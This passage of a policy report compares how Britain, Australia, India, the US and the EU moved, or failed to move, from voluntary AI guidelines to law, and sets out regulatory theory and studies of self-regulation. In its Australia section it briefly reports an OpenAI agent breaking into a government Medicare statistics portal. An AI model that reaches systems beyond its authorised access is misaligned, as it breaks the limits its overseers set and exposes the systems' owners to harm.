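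The bill is much narrower than the law Labour promised. It protects essential services such as health, energy and water, and Narayan referred to "the operators who would need to deliver" the new measures. In the earlier hospital example, such a law might require the hospital to report the attack but still let the developer skip its test.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models only when companies agree to it.

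That dependence has become an argument against legislating. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. The worry has some basis, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Narayan's October statement described weeks of talks with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" for the institute. California has passed a frontier AI law by itself, but it is home to several leading developers and so has less reason to fear losing access to their products. Japan and Australia depend on foreign developers much as Britain does, and both are planning frontier AI laws. If companies keep selling their best models in both countries after the duties take effect, Reynolds's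 argument will look much weaker.

### Australia: a plan abandoned, then a breach

Australia's government came closer than Britain's to telling companies exactly what a law would require. In September 2024 it published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping. On the same day it proposed making a nearly identical set mandatory for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models.

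The government justified the proposal as a way to prevent harm, so it did not need an incident to act. But it set no date for a bill and did not commit to passing one. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 then dropped the guardrails in favour of existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. The government had not first shown that companies were following the voluntary standard.

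On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI says that the breach was unintentional, that it exposed no private information and that the company learned of it only in August. The company told the government in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, as reported in ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026).

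On 10 November, less than seven weeks after that disclosure, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. It would enforce legal standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, with financial penalties the government has yet to specify. Companies would have to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents such as a model acting against its developers' intentions. The Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (ABC News, 2026) described the regulator as a response to the June breach.

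The breach probably explains only part of the plan. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026), ministers had already started calling for tighter regulation, and Australia was preparing AI-specific laws to start in 2027. So the government had begun to reverse its December 2025 position before the public knew about the breach.

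The breach's influence is easier to see in the details of the government's planned standards. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry by the prime minister's own department, found that OpenAI's disclosure had been too slow and badly handled. It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits. The government accepted all the recommendations, and the planned standards include a duty of rapid notification. That duty addresses the failure the inquiry found, which suggests that the breach influenced it. Drafts from before September would show whether officials had already planned it.

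The damage was also minor. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a disruption to health services, so the breach would probably have fallen below the OECD's threshold for a serious incident. PM&C concluded that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. If Australia had written a clause in 2024 promising law after a "serious incident", the breach that helped produce its new plan might not have triggered the clause.

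### India: new law as a distant option

In November 2025, India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines, drafted by a committee. The guidelines conclude that India does not need a separate AI law, given the current assessment of the risks, because existing laws can deal with many of them. They recommend voluntary measures, a governance group to coordinate ministries, and a national database of AI incidents. The action plan includes new laws among its long-term steps, to respond to emerging risks and capabilities.

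This is a political statement with a vague trigger. The guidelines do not define how large a risk would have to be to prompt a new law, set a deadline for reconsidering whether one is needed, or require the government to publish its conclusion. The incident database could make the promise more useful by giving officials evidence that existing law is failing. But if reporting is voluntary, companies with the most embarrassing incidents will have the most reason to stay silent, and the government may decide that it needs no new law because it has not heard about the problems.

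India acted much faster on deepfakes. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content and quicker removal of unlawful material. It had published a draft in October 2025, before the guidelines came out, so their mention of possible future law cannot explain the change. The ministry went from draft to binding rule in about four months because the Information Technology Act of 2000 already gave it the power to make such rules. It would probably need a new law from Parliament to address risks from frontier models that existing statutes do not cover, and Parliament had not passed a general AI statute by early 2026.

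### The United States: law without an incident

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. These included letting outside experts test their models before release and protecting the models from theft. According to the published text, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Joe Biden's administration also promised to seek bipartisan legislation. The companies and the administration therefore presented voluntary action as a temporary arrangement before law, and did not make the law conditional on a failure.

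Congress passed no such law. An executive order can impose duties quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report on the training and testing of their largest models, and President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

U.S. states then moved to regulate frontier AI themselves. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, and it bars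 them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027.

No particular accident appears to have prompted either law. Supporters mostly relied on expert warnings about what future models might do. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law made the better companies' existing practice a duty for all large developers.

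This kind of codification is politically easier than inventing new duties, because the leading companies already do much of what the law requires. It can still change behaviour, mainly at companies that had promised little and those that might later abandon their promises. Its weakness is that developers write the frameworks themselves, so a company can comply with the law by publishing modest standards and following them.

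In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. California's requirements were still in place in November 2026, when Japan's working group cited them.

### The European Union: a warning carried out slowly

The European Union's code on disinformation covers online platforms and predates today's chatbots, but it is the longest record of a voluntary code backed by an explicit warning. In April 2018, weeks after newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users, the European Commission asked platforms to agree on a code of practice. It warned that it might propose further action, including regulation, if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the companies that signed it that autumn.

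The trigger for legislation was a judgement about the code's results, which the Commission assessed in September 2020. It found that the code had led to some useful changes, but that platforms had applied it unevenly, lacked shared definitions and released too little data for anyone to measure its effect. Three months later the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act. The Act also covers illegal goods, hate speech, advertising and many other matters, so the code's failings can only be part of the explanation. The Commission might well have proposed a similar law even if every platform had followed the code perfectly.

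The Act became law in October 2022. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to elections, and they can face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It does not ban disinformation. The signatories rewrote the code in 2022 to fit the coming law, and since July 2025 it has served as an official code of conduct under the Act. Under this form of co-regulation, joining is still voluntary, but regulators can use the code as a benchmark when they judge whether a platform has managed its risks.

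Twitter (now X) left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, about three months before the Digital Services Act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. Under a purely voluntary system, leaving would have ended its obligations, but the company was still bound by the Act.

But the link to binding law also gave companies a reason to promise less. In January 2025, before the code gained its new status, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking. A company that signed an ambitious pledge when breaking it carried no penalty may reconsider once a regulator can use the pledge as evidence. Governments that plan to turn AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into law should expect some companies to scale back their commitments first.

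### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Stated trigger | Most likely cause of the outcome | Time taken | Result in late 2026, or at the latest date shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary measures and existing powers judged inadequate, and a suitable remedy found | Preference for growth and fear of losing access to models | 34 months since the 2024 statement | No frontier AI law; amendment to a cyber security bill |
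| Australia | None; the 2024 proposal was preventive | Growing concern about AI, reinforced by the OpenAI breach | 26 months from the first proposal to the new plan; under 7 weeks from the breach's disclosure | First plan abandoned; regulator and binding standards announced |
| India | Emerging risks and capabilities | Officials considered existing law sufficient | No deadline | Voluntary guidelines; binding labels for AI content by a separate route (early 2026) |
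| United States | None; the commitments were to last until regulation | State legislators turned company practice into law | 26 months from the commitments to SB 53 | No federal law replaced the commitments; laws in California and New York |
| European Union | Unsatisfactory results | Weak compliance with the code, alongside wider concerns about platforms | 54 months from the warning to the Act | Code attached to binding duties |

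These five cases were chosen because their governments discussed future law in public, so they cannot show how often such promises succeed. They leave out governments that published guidelines and never mentioned legislation, and governments that legislated without trying guidelines first. The cases are also not independent of one another. Australian and British ministers were responding to some of the same AI agents, and a company that changes its practices to comply with Californian law may change them everywhere.

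The cases still rule out some simple claims. California shows that a legislature can pass a frontier AI law before a disaster. Britain shows that a written promise can fail to produce a law even when two parties repeat it in government and incidents abroad increase the pressure. Australia's breach suggests that an incident can matter politically without causing much harm, especially if it embarrasses the government and the company responsible is slow to admit it.

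Voluntary rules do not always lead to law. They did within two to five years in California and the EU, but Britain's planned bill has not appeared and Australia dropped its guardrails. Companies deciding how seriously to take the next warning of legislation can see those cases too. An abandoned plan might also mean that the voluntary rules worked so well that law became unnecessary. A government would need evidence of what companies did to support that explanation, and neither Britain nor Australia based its retreat on such evidence.

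The comparison also depends on when it is made. In January 2026 Australia would have counted as a country that had given up on binding AI rules, but by November it was planning some of the most demanding ones outside the EU. Britain's position could change just as quickly.

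## Theory: when the threat of law makes firms follow guidelines

A firm may follow a guideline because its customers expect it to, because its managers think it is right, or because it wants to keep a stricter law away. Economists and legal scholars have analyzed when this last motive is strong enough to matter. It is strongest when a government deals with a single firm and can see what the firm does. It is much weaker when the law would cover a whole industry and an accident at any firm could trigger it. In that case, firms also have a reason to hide accidents.

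### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that a regulator should first try to persuade a firm to comply and get tougher only if persuasion fails. In one of their examples, the regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, then to a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom. If the firm starts complying, the regulator goes back to treating it gently.

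Part of Ayres and Braithwaite's argument comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had described enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by exploiting the other's cooperation but both do badly if both try it. A good strategy in such games is "tit for tat": cooperate first, retaliate when the other side cheats, and forgive when it stops. A firm that cheats gains for one round but loses in later ones. This works only if the regulator and the firm will deal with each other again, and Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that persuasion fails with a determined profit-seeker that the regulator will meet only once. The strategy also fails if the regulator doesn't notice the cheating, as when an AI developer secretly skips a safety test.

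The rest of the argument comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He quite often saw nursing home managers do expensive things because the law required them, even when nobody would have punished them for refusing. Treating such people as crooks insults them and encourages them to fight the regulator. But other managers will exploit a regulator that never punishes anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite cited Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible.

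The penalties in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as those at the top. Some agencies have only one real power, such as taking a television station off the air, and firms know it is so drastic that the agency can hardly ever use it. A government that could only publish guidelines or ban an AI developer would have the same problem. Intermediate penalties also make stalling less profitable. Without them, a firm can save money by drawing out negotiations, because every month of talks postpones the cost of complying.

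### From one firm to a whole industry

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a separate pyramid for the move from guidelines to law. An industry starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the state moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The next level is ordinary regulation with discretionary penalties, and the top level is regulation with mandatory penalties. California's SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation, although the state does not approve developers' safety frameworks first.

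The case for being tough with a single firm applies only partly to an industry. A fine falls on the firm that cheated and shows Bowles's 75% that cheating is punished, but a new statute burdens the 75% as well. Forgiveness is also harder, because a regulator can stop fining a firm as soon as it improves, while parliaments seldom repeal a law to reward good behaviour.

Ayres and Braithwaite saw an advantage in threatening a whole industry. The stakes are larger and the odds are harder to judge, so officials have more room to bluff. A worried trade association may then discipline members that "free ride on the regulatory future of the industry". This works only if the association knows what its members are doing, which is plausible for a public activity such as advertising but much less so for security tests inside rival AI companies.

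### What a threat is worth to one firm

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, put the threat of law into a simple economic model, which they published the following year as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a law. A firm that cares only about its expected costs will accept if

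V ≤ p × L

where V is the cost of the voluntary measures, p is the probability of a law if the firm refuses, and L is what the law would cost the firm. If the law would cost $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm will accept voluntary measures that cost up to $30 million. If they would cost $40 million, it will take its chances with the legislature.

A moderate threat can achieve a lot if voluntary action is cheap. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes based on a textbook by the economist Charles Kolstad, has an example in which cutting pollution by *a* units brings society benefits worth 100*a* − *a*²/2. Each unit costs the firm 20 under a law but only 10 under a voluntary agreement, which lets the firm choose its own methods. The best law would require a cut of 80 units, because any further cut would cost more than it was worth. Complying would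 cost the firm 1,600. If the chance of a law is 50%, the firm will therefore spend up to 800 voluntarily, which also pays for 80 units. With a 10% chance, it will agree to 16 units at most. (The notes print different answers, which do not follow from their own formulas.)

The result depends heavily on voluntary action costing less. If each unit cost 20 whether it was voluntary or required by law, a 50% threat would secure only 40 units. The result also depends on who bargains better. Any agreement above 20 units is better for society than waiting for a law that may never pass, so a firm that bargains hard could persuade the regulator to accept just over a quarter of the legal standard. Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides, but the level agreed depends on the probability of legislation. The existence of an agreement is therefore poor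 evidence that the threat of law was strong.

The formula also assumes that accepting the agreement ends the threat. Suppose instead that the chance of a law is 30% if the firm refuses and 20% if it accepts. The agreement reduces the chance by ten percentage points, so it is worth $10 million to the firm instead of $30 million. It may be worth somewhat more if the firm's spending under the agreement goes to things that the law would later require anyway. Governments can rarely promise that no future parliament will legislate, so a firm should consider how much its own conduct changes the chance of a law more than how likely a law is overall.

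### When any of ten firms can trigger the law

If an accident is what triggers the law, a single firm's conduct may barely change the odds that it passes. Suppose a new law would cost each of ten firms $100 million, and the government passes such a law after half of all serious incidents. The chance of an incident in the coming year is 10%, and one of the firms can reduce it to 9% by spending $3 million on safety.

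| | Without the spending | With the spending | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Chance of a law | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| Expected cost of the law to this firm | $5 million | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected cost of the law to all ten firms | $50 million | $45 million | $5 million |

The industry would come out $2 million ahead, but the firm would pay $3 million to save itself $0.5 million, because nine-tenths of the benefit would go to its competitors. Each competitor faces the same choice, so all ten firms may decide not to spend, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

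The firm would have other reasons to prevent an incident, such as lawsuits and the loss of customers. If these losses came to $250 million, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save the firm another $2.5 million on average, enough to break even. The threat of law would still provide only a sixth of the incentive the firm needs.

Free-riding does not always ruin a voluntary scheme. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) studied an industry that will have to pay a pollution tax unless it meets a fixed target. In their simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units and earn a profit of 100, and the government wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16.

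- If both firms cut their emissions to 8, each earns 96.
- If only one firm takes part, it has to cut its emissions to 6 and earns 84, while the other still earns 100.
- If neither takes part, the government imposes the tax and each firm earns 64.

Each firm would prefer the other to make the cuts. But if a firm expects the other to do nothing, it earns 84 by making all the cuts itself and only 64 by doing nothing too, so one firm makes them all. This is unfair and somewhat wasteful, since two small cuts would have cost less in total than one large one, but the industry meets its pollution target.

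The firm that makes the cuts does so because it knows the tax will follow otherwise. No firm in the ten-firm example has that much influence over whether the tax is imposed. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* reaches the related result that, where participants and non-participants benefit equally, no voluntary agreement survives unless the regulator sets a target for the industry. "No serious incidents" is a poor target because whether an incident occurs depends partly on luck.

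Firms could try to give themselves more influence by contract. Suppose seven of the ten agree to spend $3 million each, on the condition that the deal ends if any of them leaves. If each firm's spending cuts the risk by another percentage point, the chance of an incident falls to 3% and each firm saves $3.5 million. A member that left would keep its $3 million but lose the $3.5 million saving, so all seven have a reason to stay. The other three firms benefit without paying. Without the condition, leaving would cost a member only $0.5 million, so members would leave. The members would also have to check that everyone was spending the money, which is the same problem a trade association has.

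### The incentive to hide an incident

Now suppose that one of the ten firms has had an incident that nobody else knows about. If disclosing it would raise the chance of a law by five percentage points, disclosure would cost the firm $5 million in expectation. If the firm hides the incident and there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, the penalty has to exceed $50 million for disclosure to be cheaper. With a 50% chance, a penalty above $10 million is enough, but a purely voluntary guideline carries no penalty.

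Discovery of a concealed incident might make a law more likely, because people tend to be angrier about a cover-up than about an accident. Australia's planned duty of rapid notification followed complaints about how slowly OpenAI had disclosed its breach. If exposure would raise the chance of a law by 15 percentage points and prompt disclosure by only five, a firm that wants to avoid a law should disclose when it thinks the chance of discovery is more than one in three, even if there is no fine. Near misses are easier to hide because there are no victims to ask questions.

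Competitors make the problem worse, because disclosure would cost the ten firms $50 million in total. A trade association that would have helped prevent the incident now has a reason to help hide it. Concealment also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. If firms hide half of their incidents, a law will follow only a quarter of all incidents instead of half, and the firm that spends $3 million on safety will save $0.25 million instead of $0.5 million.

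Making the trigger firmer does not solve this and, in this example, would encourage secrecy more than safety. If a law followed every known incident instead of half of them, the firm's saving from its $3 million of safety spending would double to $1 million, still less than it spent. If disclosing an incident also had twice the effect on the chance of a law, the gain from hiding one would double to $10 million.

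A threat of regulation can make firms more open. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled firms whose government might impose stricter disclosure rules. The firms disclosed more, though mostly just enough to deter the new rules. In that model, the government was threatening to act because firms disclosed too little, so disclosing more made regulation less likely. Disclosing an accident may instead make regulation more likely, because it can give lawmakers a reason to act.

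### Why firms might not believe the threat

These calculations treat the probability of a law as a known number, but firms have to guess it. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "shadow of hierarchy" to mean the influence of possible government decisions on private rule-making. This influence can come from inducements as well as threats. How firms respond to a threat depends on how likely they think legislators are to carry it out and what form they expect the law to take.

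Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, considered how legislators' prior commitments, reputation, and emotions could make a threat credible. Legislators who have publicly promised to act will look weak if they back down. If they have carried out earlier threats, firms are more likely to believe the next one. Britain's failure to produce its promised AI bill has presumably made its threats less credible. Anger helps because firms know that angry legislators may pass a law they would have rejected as too costly when calm. This is one way an incident could make a threat credible again, although the effect may fade as the anger does.

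Governments can also bluff. Ayres and Braithwaite described research by Keith Hawkins on British water pollution inspectors, who made prosecution sound inevitable and terrible even though the fines were tiny. Any firm willing to go to court could have exposed the bluff. In contrast, a survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them, which Ayres and Braithwaite called "benign big guns". This fits their theory that regulators with severe penalties available can rely on persuasion, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

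Firms can also lobby to make a law less likely. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the probability of a law as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. In the earlier example of a $100 million law, suppose $5 million of lobbying would reduce the chance of a law from 30% to 20%. The most the firm would spend on voluntary measures would fall from $30 million to $20 million. The lobbying would save the firm twice what it cost, without making anyone safer.

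Some firms also threaten governments. According to *Influence by Intimidation*, a firm that convinces a regulator it can cause enough political trouble may stop a rule before officials propose it, or make them withdraw it afterwards. An AI developer could also withhold its newest models from a country, as British ministers say they fear. Braithwaite later recognised that poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, and proposed "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in allies to add pressure. Rich countries without a leading AI developer may need to do the same, for example by agreeing on common rules, so that a developer that withheld its models would lose several markets at once.

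Other firms may not see the law as a threat. SRCC's notes point out that firms sometimes act early to promote rules that would hurt their competitors. If a law would cost a large developer $100 million but drive away rivals that cost it $150 million in profits, the developer has no reason to follow a guideline to prevent the law, though it may still follow the guideline to show legislators that the requirements are practical.

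### Changing the incentives

The most direct remedy for free-riding is to penalise the firm that creates the risk. In the ten-firm example, a fine of more than $250 million on whichever firm caused an incident would make the $3 million of safety spending worthwhile, provided the firm was certain to pay. But a fine that large would give the firm a strong reason to hide the incident.

A government could instead penalise unsafe conduct before anything goes wrong. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a firm that skips a $3 million test, a $10 million fine costs the firm $5 million on average, so it saves money by running the test. The fine can be much smaller than one imposed only after a disaster, because skipped tests are much more common and inspectors can look for them at any time. But officials have to know which tests are worth requiring. Japan's proposed indirect penalties ease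 that problem, but they let a first failure go unpunished.

Under protected reporting, a firm that promptly reports an incident is not punished for what it reports. This protection removes only part of the cost of disclosure. If reporting would expose the firm to a $4 million fine and raise the expected cost of a new law by $5 million, the firm still faces the $5 million. The government could reduce this remaining cost by publishing reports without naming firms, though the reports might still lead to a law covering the whole industry. It could also keep the reports secret, but then the public would not learn about failures that might justify a law.

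So protection for firms that report probably has to come with a penalty for firms that do not. The penalty can be smaller if concealment is easier to detect. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% reduced the necessary penalty from $50 million to $10 million. Tips from employees may be the best way to detect concealment. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia nearly always received a useful tip from somebody on the staff, and that friendly inspectors learned more than hostile ones. Employees also talked because they feared being punished themselves, and they would not have had that fear if the agency never punished anyone.

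Reserve powers help make the threat of law credible. Stahn points out in *Voluntary management of fisheries under the threat of uncertain legislation* that a threatened law still has to get through the legislature. A reserve power is already law, so firms only have to guess whether and how the minister will use it.

It would also answer some of Halfteck's democratic objections to threats. He argued that threats let legislators impose policies without majority support and without facing a presidential veto or court review. He concluded that in the long term the damage always outweighs the benefits. That seems too strong, since a mild warning about a dangerous product surely does little damage. But he proposed a useful alternative, a statute that takes effect later, applies only under certain conditions, and eventually expires. Legislators would have to vote on the conditions in public, and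 courts could review how the government applied them.

A reserve power that binds the whole industry after an incident would not solve the free-riding problem, and might give firms a stronger reason to hide incidents because the threat would be more credible. The theory supports a power that the minister can use against only the firm that skipped a test or concealed an accident, without affecting its more careful competitors. Inspections and a duty to report would already have to be in force, because otherwise the minister would have no reliable way to identify that firm.

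## Statistical studies of accidents, threats and self-regulation

Researchers have studied whether accidents produce new laws and whether the threat of a law makes companies behave better. The studies are mostly from the United States and mostly about polluting industries. They found that disasters usually attract political attention and can speed up a law that officials have already drafted. The evidence on the threat of a law is more mixed, partly because companies that join voluntary codes differ from those that stay out.

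### From disasters to political attention

Carpenter and Sin (2007) point out in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars of regulation commonly say new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. A list of famous laws is weak evidence for this claim because it leaves out the accidents that led to no new law.

Suppose an industry has 100 serious accidents in 30 years, and the legislature passes 12 safety laws, each within a year of an accident. A researcher who starts with the laws will find that all 12 followed an accident, but one who starts with the accidents will find only 12 laws for 100 accidents. Even the timing of those 12 laws may be a coincidence, because an industry with more than three accidents a year has nearly always had one recently.

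In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called these "focusing events" because they suddenly make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. Much of his evidence came from testimony to the US Congress. He coded each witness's affiliation and tone, according to a student's notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. According to lecture slides from the same site, he expected the political response to depend on media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups mobilised, and witnesses' attitudes to existing policy.

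In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) reported that most of these events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. After a disaster, interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill had an unusually large effect. Birkland concluded that public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

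Attention does not always lead to prevention. According to the slides, witnesses at earthquake hearings talked mainly about disaster relief when a particular earthquake was under discussion, and otherwise mainly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief in both situations. According to another set of student notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland attributed the greater interest in preventing earthquake damage to a broad and cohesive coalition of people working on it. A disaster may therefore do more for prevention if somebody has already been developing proposals.

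This research measures attention much better than it measures legislation, which is its main weakness for judging escalation routes. An accident can dominate hearings for months without changing the law. The findings also come from one legislature and only four kinds of disaster.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

The US drug law of 1938 followed a disaster. In autumn 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. At the time, companies did not need government approval to sell a new drug. In June 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over the release of new drugs.

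Carpenter and Sin studied this case using the records of the FDA, congressional committees and the American Medical Association, and the papers of Royal Copeland, the senator behind the bill. Their sources include Senate hearings from December 1933, early 1934 and March 1935, and House hearings from the summer of 1935. Congress had therefore been considering a replacement for the old law for nearly four years when the deaths occurred. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the Act, covers a five-year struggle between interest groups.

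The bill predated the deaths, so they could not have put it on the agenda, but they probably affected when it passed. After years of delay, it became law within nine months of the disaster. The advocacy group ACSH describes how mothers of young victims wrote to Roosevelt and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law. Supporters could direct this anger towards the existing bill. British ministers similarly used an existing bill, on cyber security, in October 2026.

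The deaths probably changed the bill's contents too. The FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* lists what the agency wanted when Roosevelt took office, including food standards, a ban on false claims about what drugs could treat, factory inspections, and authority over cosmetics and medical devices. The list, which is incomplete, does not mention a safety review before a new drug goes on sale. That requirement addresses the failure that killed 105 people, so it is the part of the Act most likely to have come from the disaster. Much of the rest might eventually have passed without the disaster.

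This is a single case, chosen because a law followed, so it cannot show how often deaths lead to legislation. The passage of the Act also does not show that it made anyone safer. The best evidence that it did came more than twenty years later, when thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug, using the power of safety review that Congress had created in 1938. This comparison between countries is much stronger evidence than a fall in American drug deaths after 1938 would be, although one drug cannot show the Act's overall effect. A full assessment would also have to count patients harmed by delays to useful drugs.

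### Political pressure and toxic chemicals

The effect of a threatened law on conduct is harder to measure, because nobody can observe a threat directly. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, 2000) used membership of environmental groups as a proxy for the threat. They reasoned that American states with more members per resident were more likely to regulate polluters or enforce federal rules strictly, and that companies in those states would therefore cut pollution voluntarily.

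In their theory, companies cut pollution voluntarily to keep campaigners out of politics, whereas in the voluntary-agreement model they bargain with a regulator. Campaigners need time and money to organise, and if they need a lot of either, companies can ignore them. As organising gets easier, companies have to cut pollution more to make a campaign not worthwhile. But if organising becomes too easy, companies may stop making voluntary cuts, because they would face a campaign for regulation anyway. More political pressure can therefore reduce voluntary effort once a law looks unavoidable.

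In the 1998 working-paper version, Maxwell and his co-authors followed releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992 and compared states with different numbers of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members. They divided each state's releases by the value of goods shipped by seven polluting industries, so that a state would not look dirty just because it had more factories. They also adjusted for income, population, and land and water area.

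One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a fall in releases of about 5% of the average. This is a modest effect for a large difference in membership, since the average state had 2.2 members per thousand. Releases per dollar of shipments also fell across the states as a whole, though not in Montana, by about 9% of the average each year for reasons that membership does not explain. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40% over the period, and differences in political pressure between states account for only a small part of that.

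The main weakness is the measure of threat. A state with many environmentalists may be more likely to pass a law, but its companies may also face more lawsuits, protests and customers who care about pollution. Environmentalists may also choose to live in cleaner states. To deal with this last problem, Maxwell and his co-authors predicted membership from other characteristics, including education and voting. But educated residents could also pressure a local factory without joining a group or threatening it with a law.

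Reputation is an especially plausible alternative because the federal government started publishing data on each factory's toxic releases in June 1989, in the middle of the study period. The working paper cites research by James Hamilton, who found that companies named in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose stock fell the most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors may have feared new laws, but they may also have feared lawsuits or wasteful management.

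Maxwell and his co-authors had some evidence that the threat of federal regulation influenced companies. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to halve their releases of the same 17 chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Those releases fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals in the public data. The request may have signalled that regulation was coming, but the EPA also gave companies favourable publicity and technical help, so the threat alone may not explain the larger fall.

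Changes in the economy can also produce misleading results. According to The Society Pages, Paul Stretesky and colleagues found that toxic releases fell as prosecutions and corporate self-policing increased, but that neither policy appeared to have any effect once they accounted for national output and the number of factories. Maxwell and his co-authors partly avoided this problem by adjusting for the value of shipments, but a state's industries can still become cleaner because old factories close.

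### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a more direct test of a voluntary code. The main American chemical trade association created it in 1989, after public opinion of the industry had collapsed, and required all its members to adopt it. The 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company.

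*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the code could force companies to do. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for noncompliance, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

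Three studies compared members with other American chemical companies. King and Lenox studied pollution, as did Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents in a companion article, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*.

| Study | Sample | Result for members, compared with non-members |
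|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, about 1,500 companies, 1987–1996 | Pollution improved no faster, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1,759 companies, 1988–2001 | Pollution 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1,867 companies, 1988–2001 | Accidents 69.3% less likely, with a much smaller reduction under a second method |

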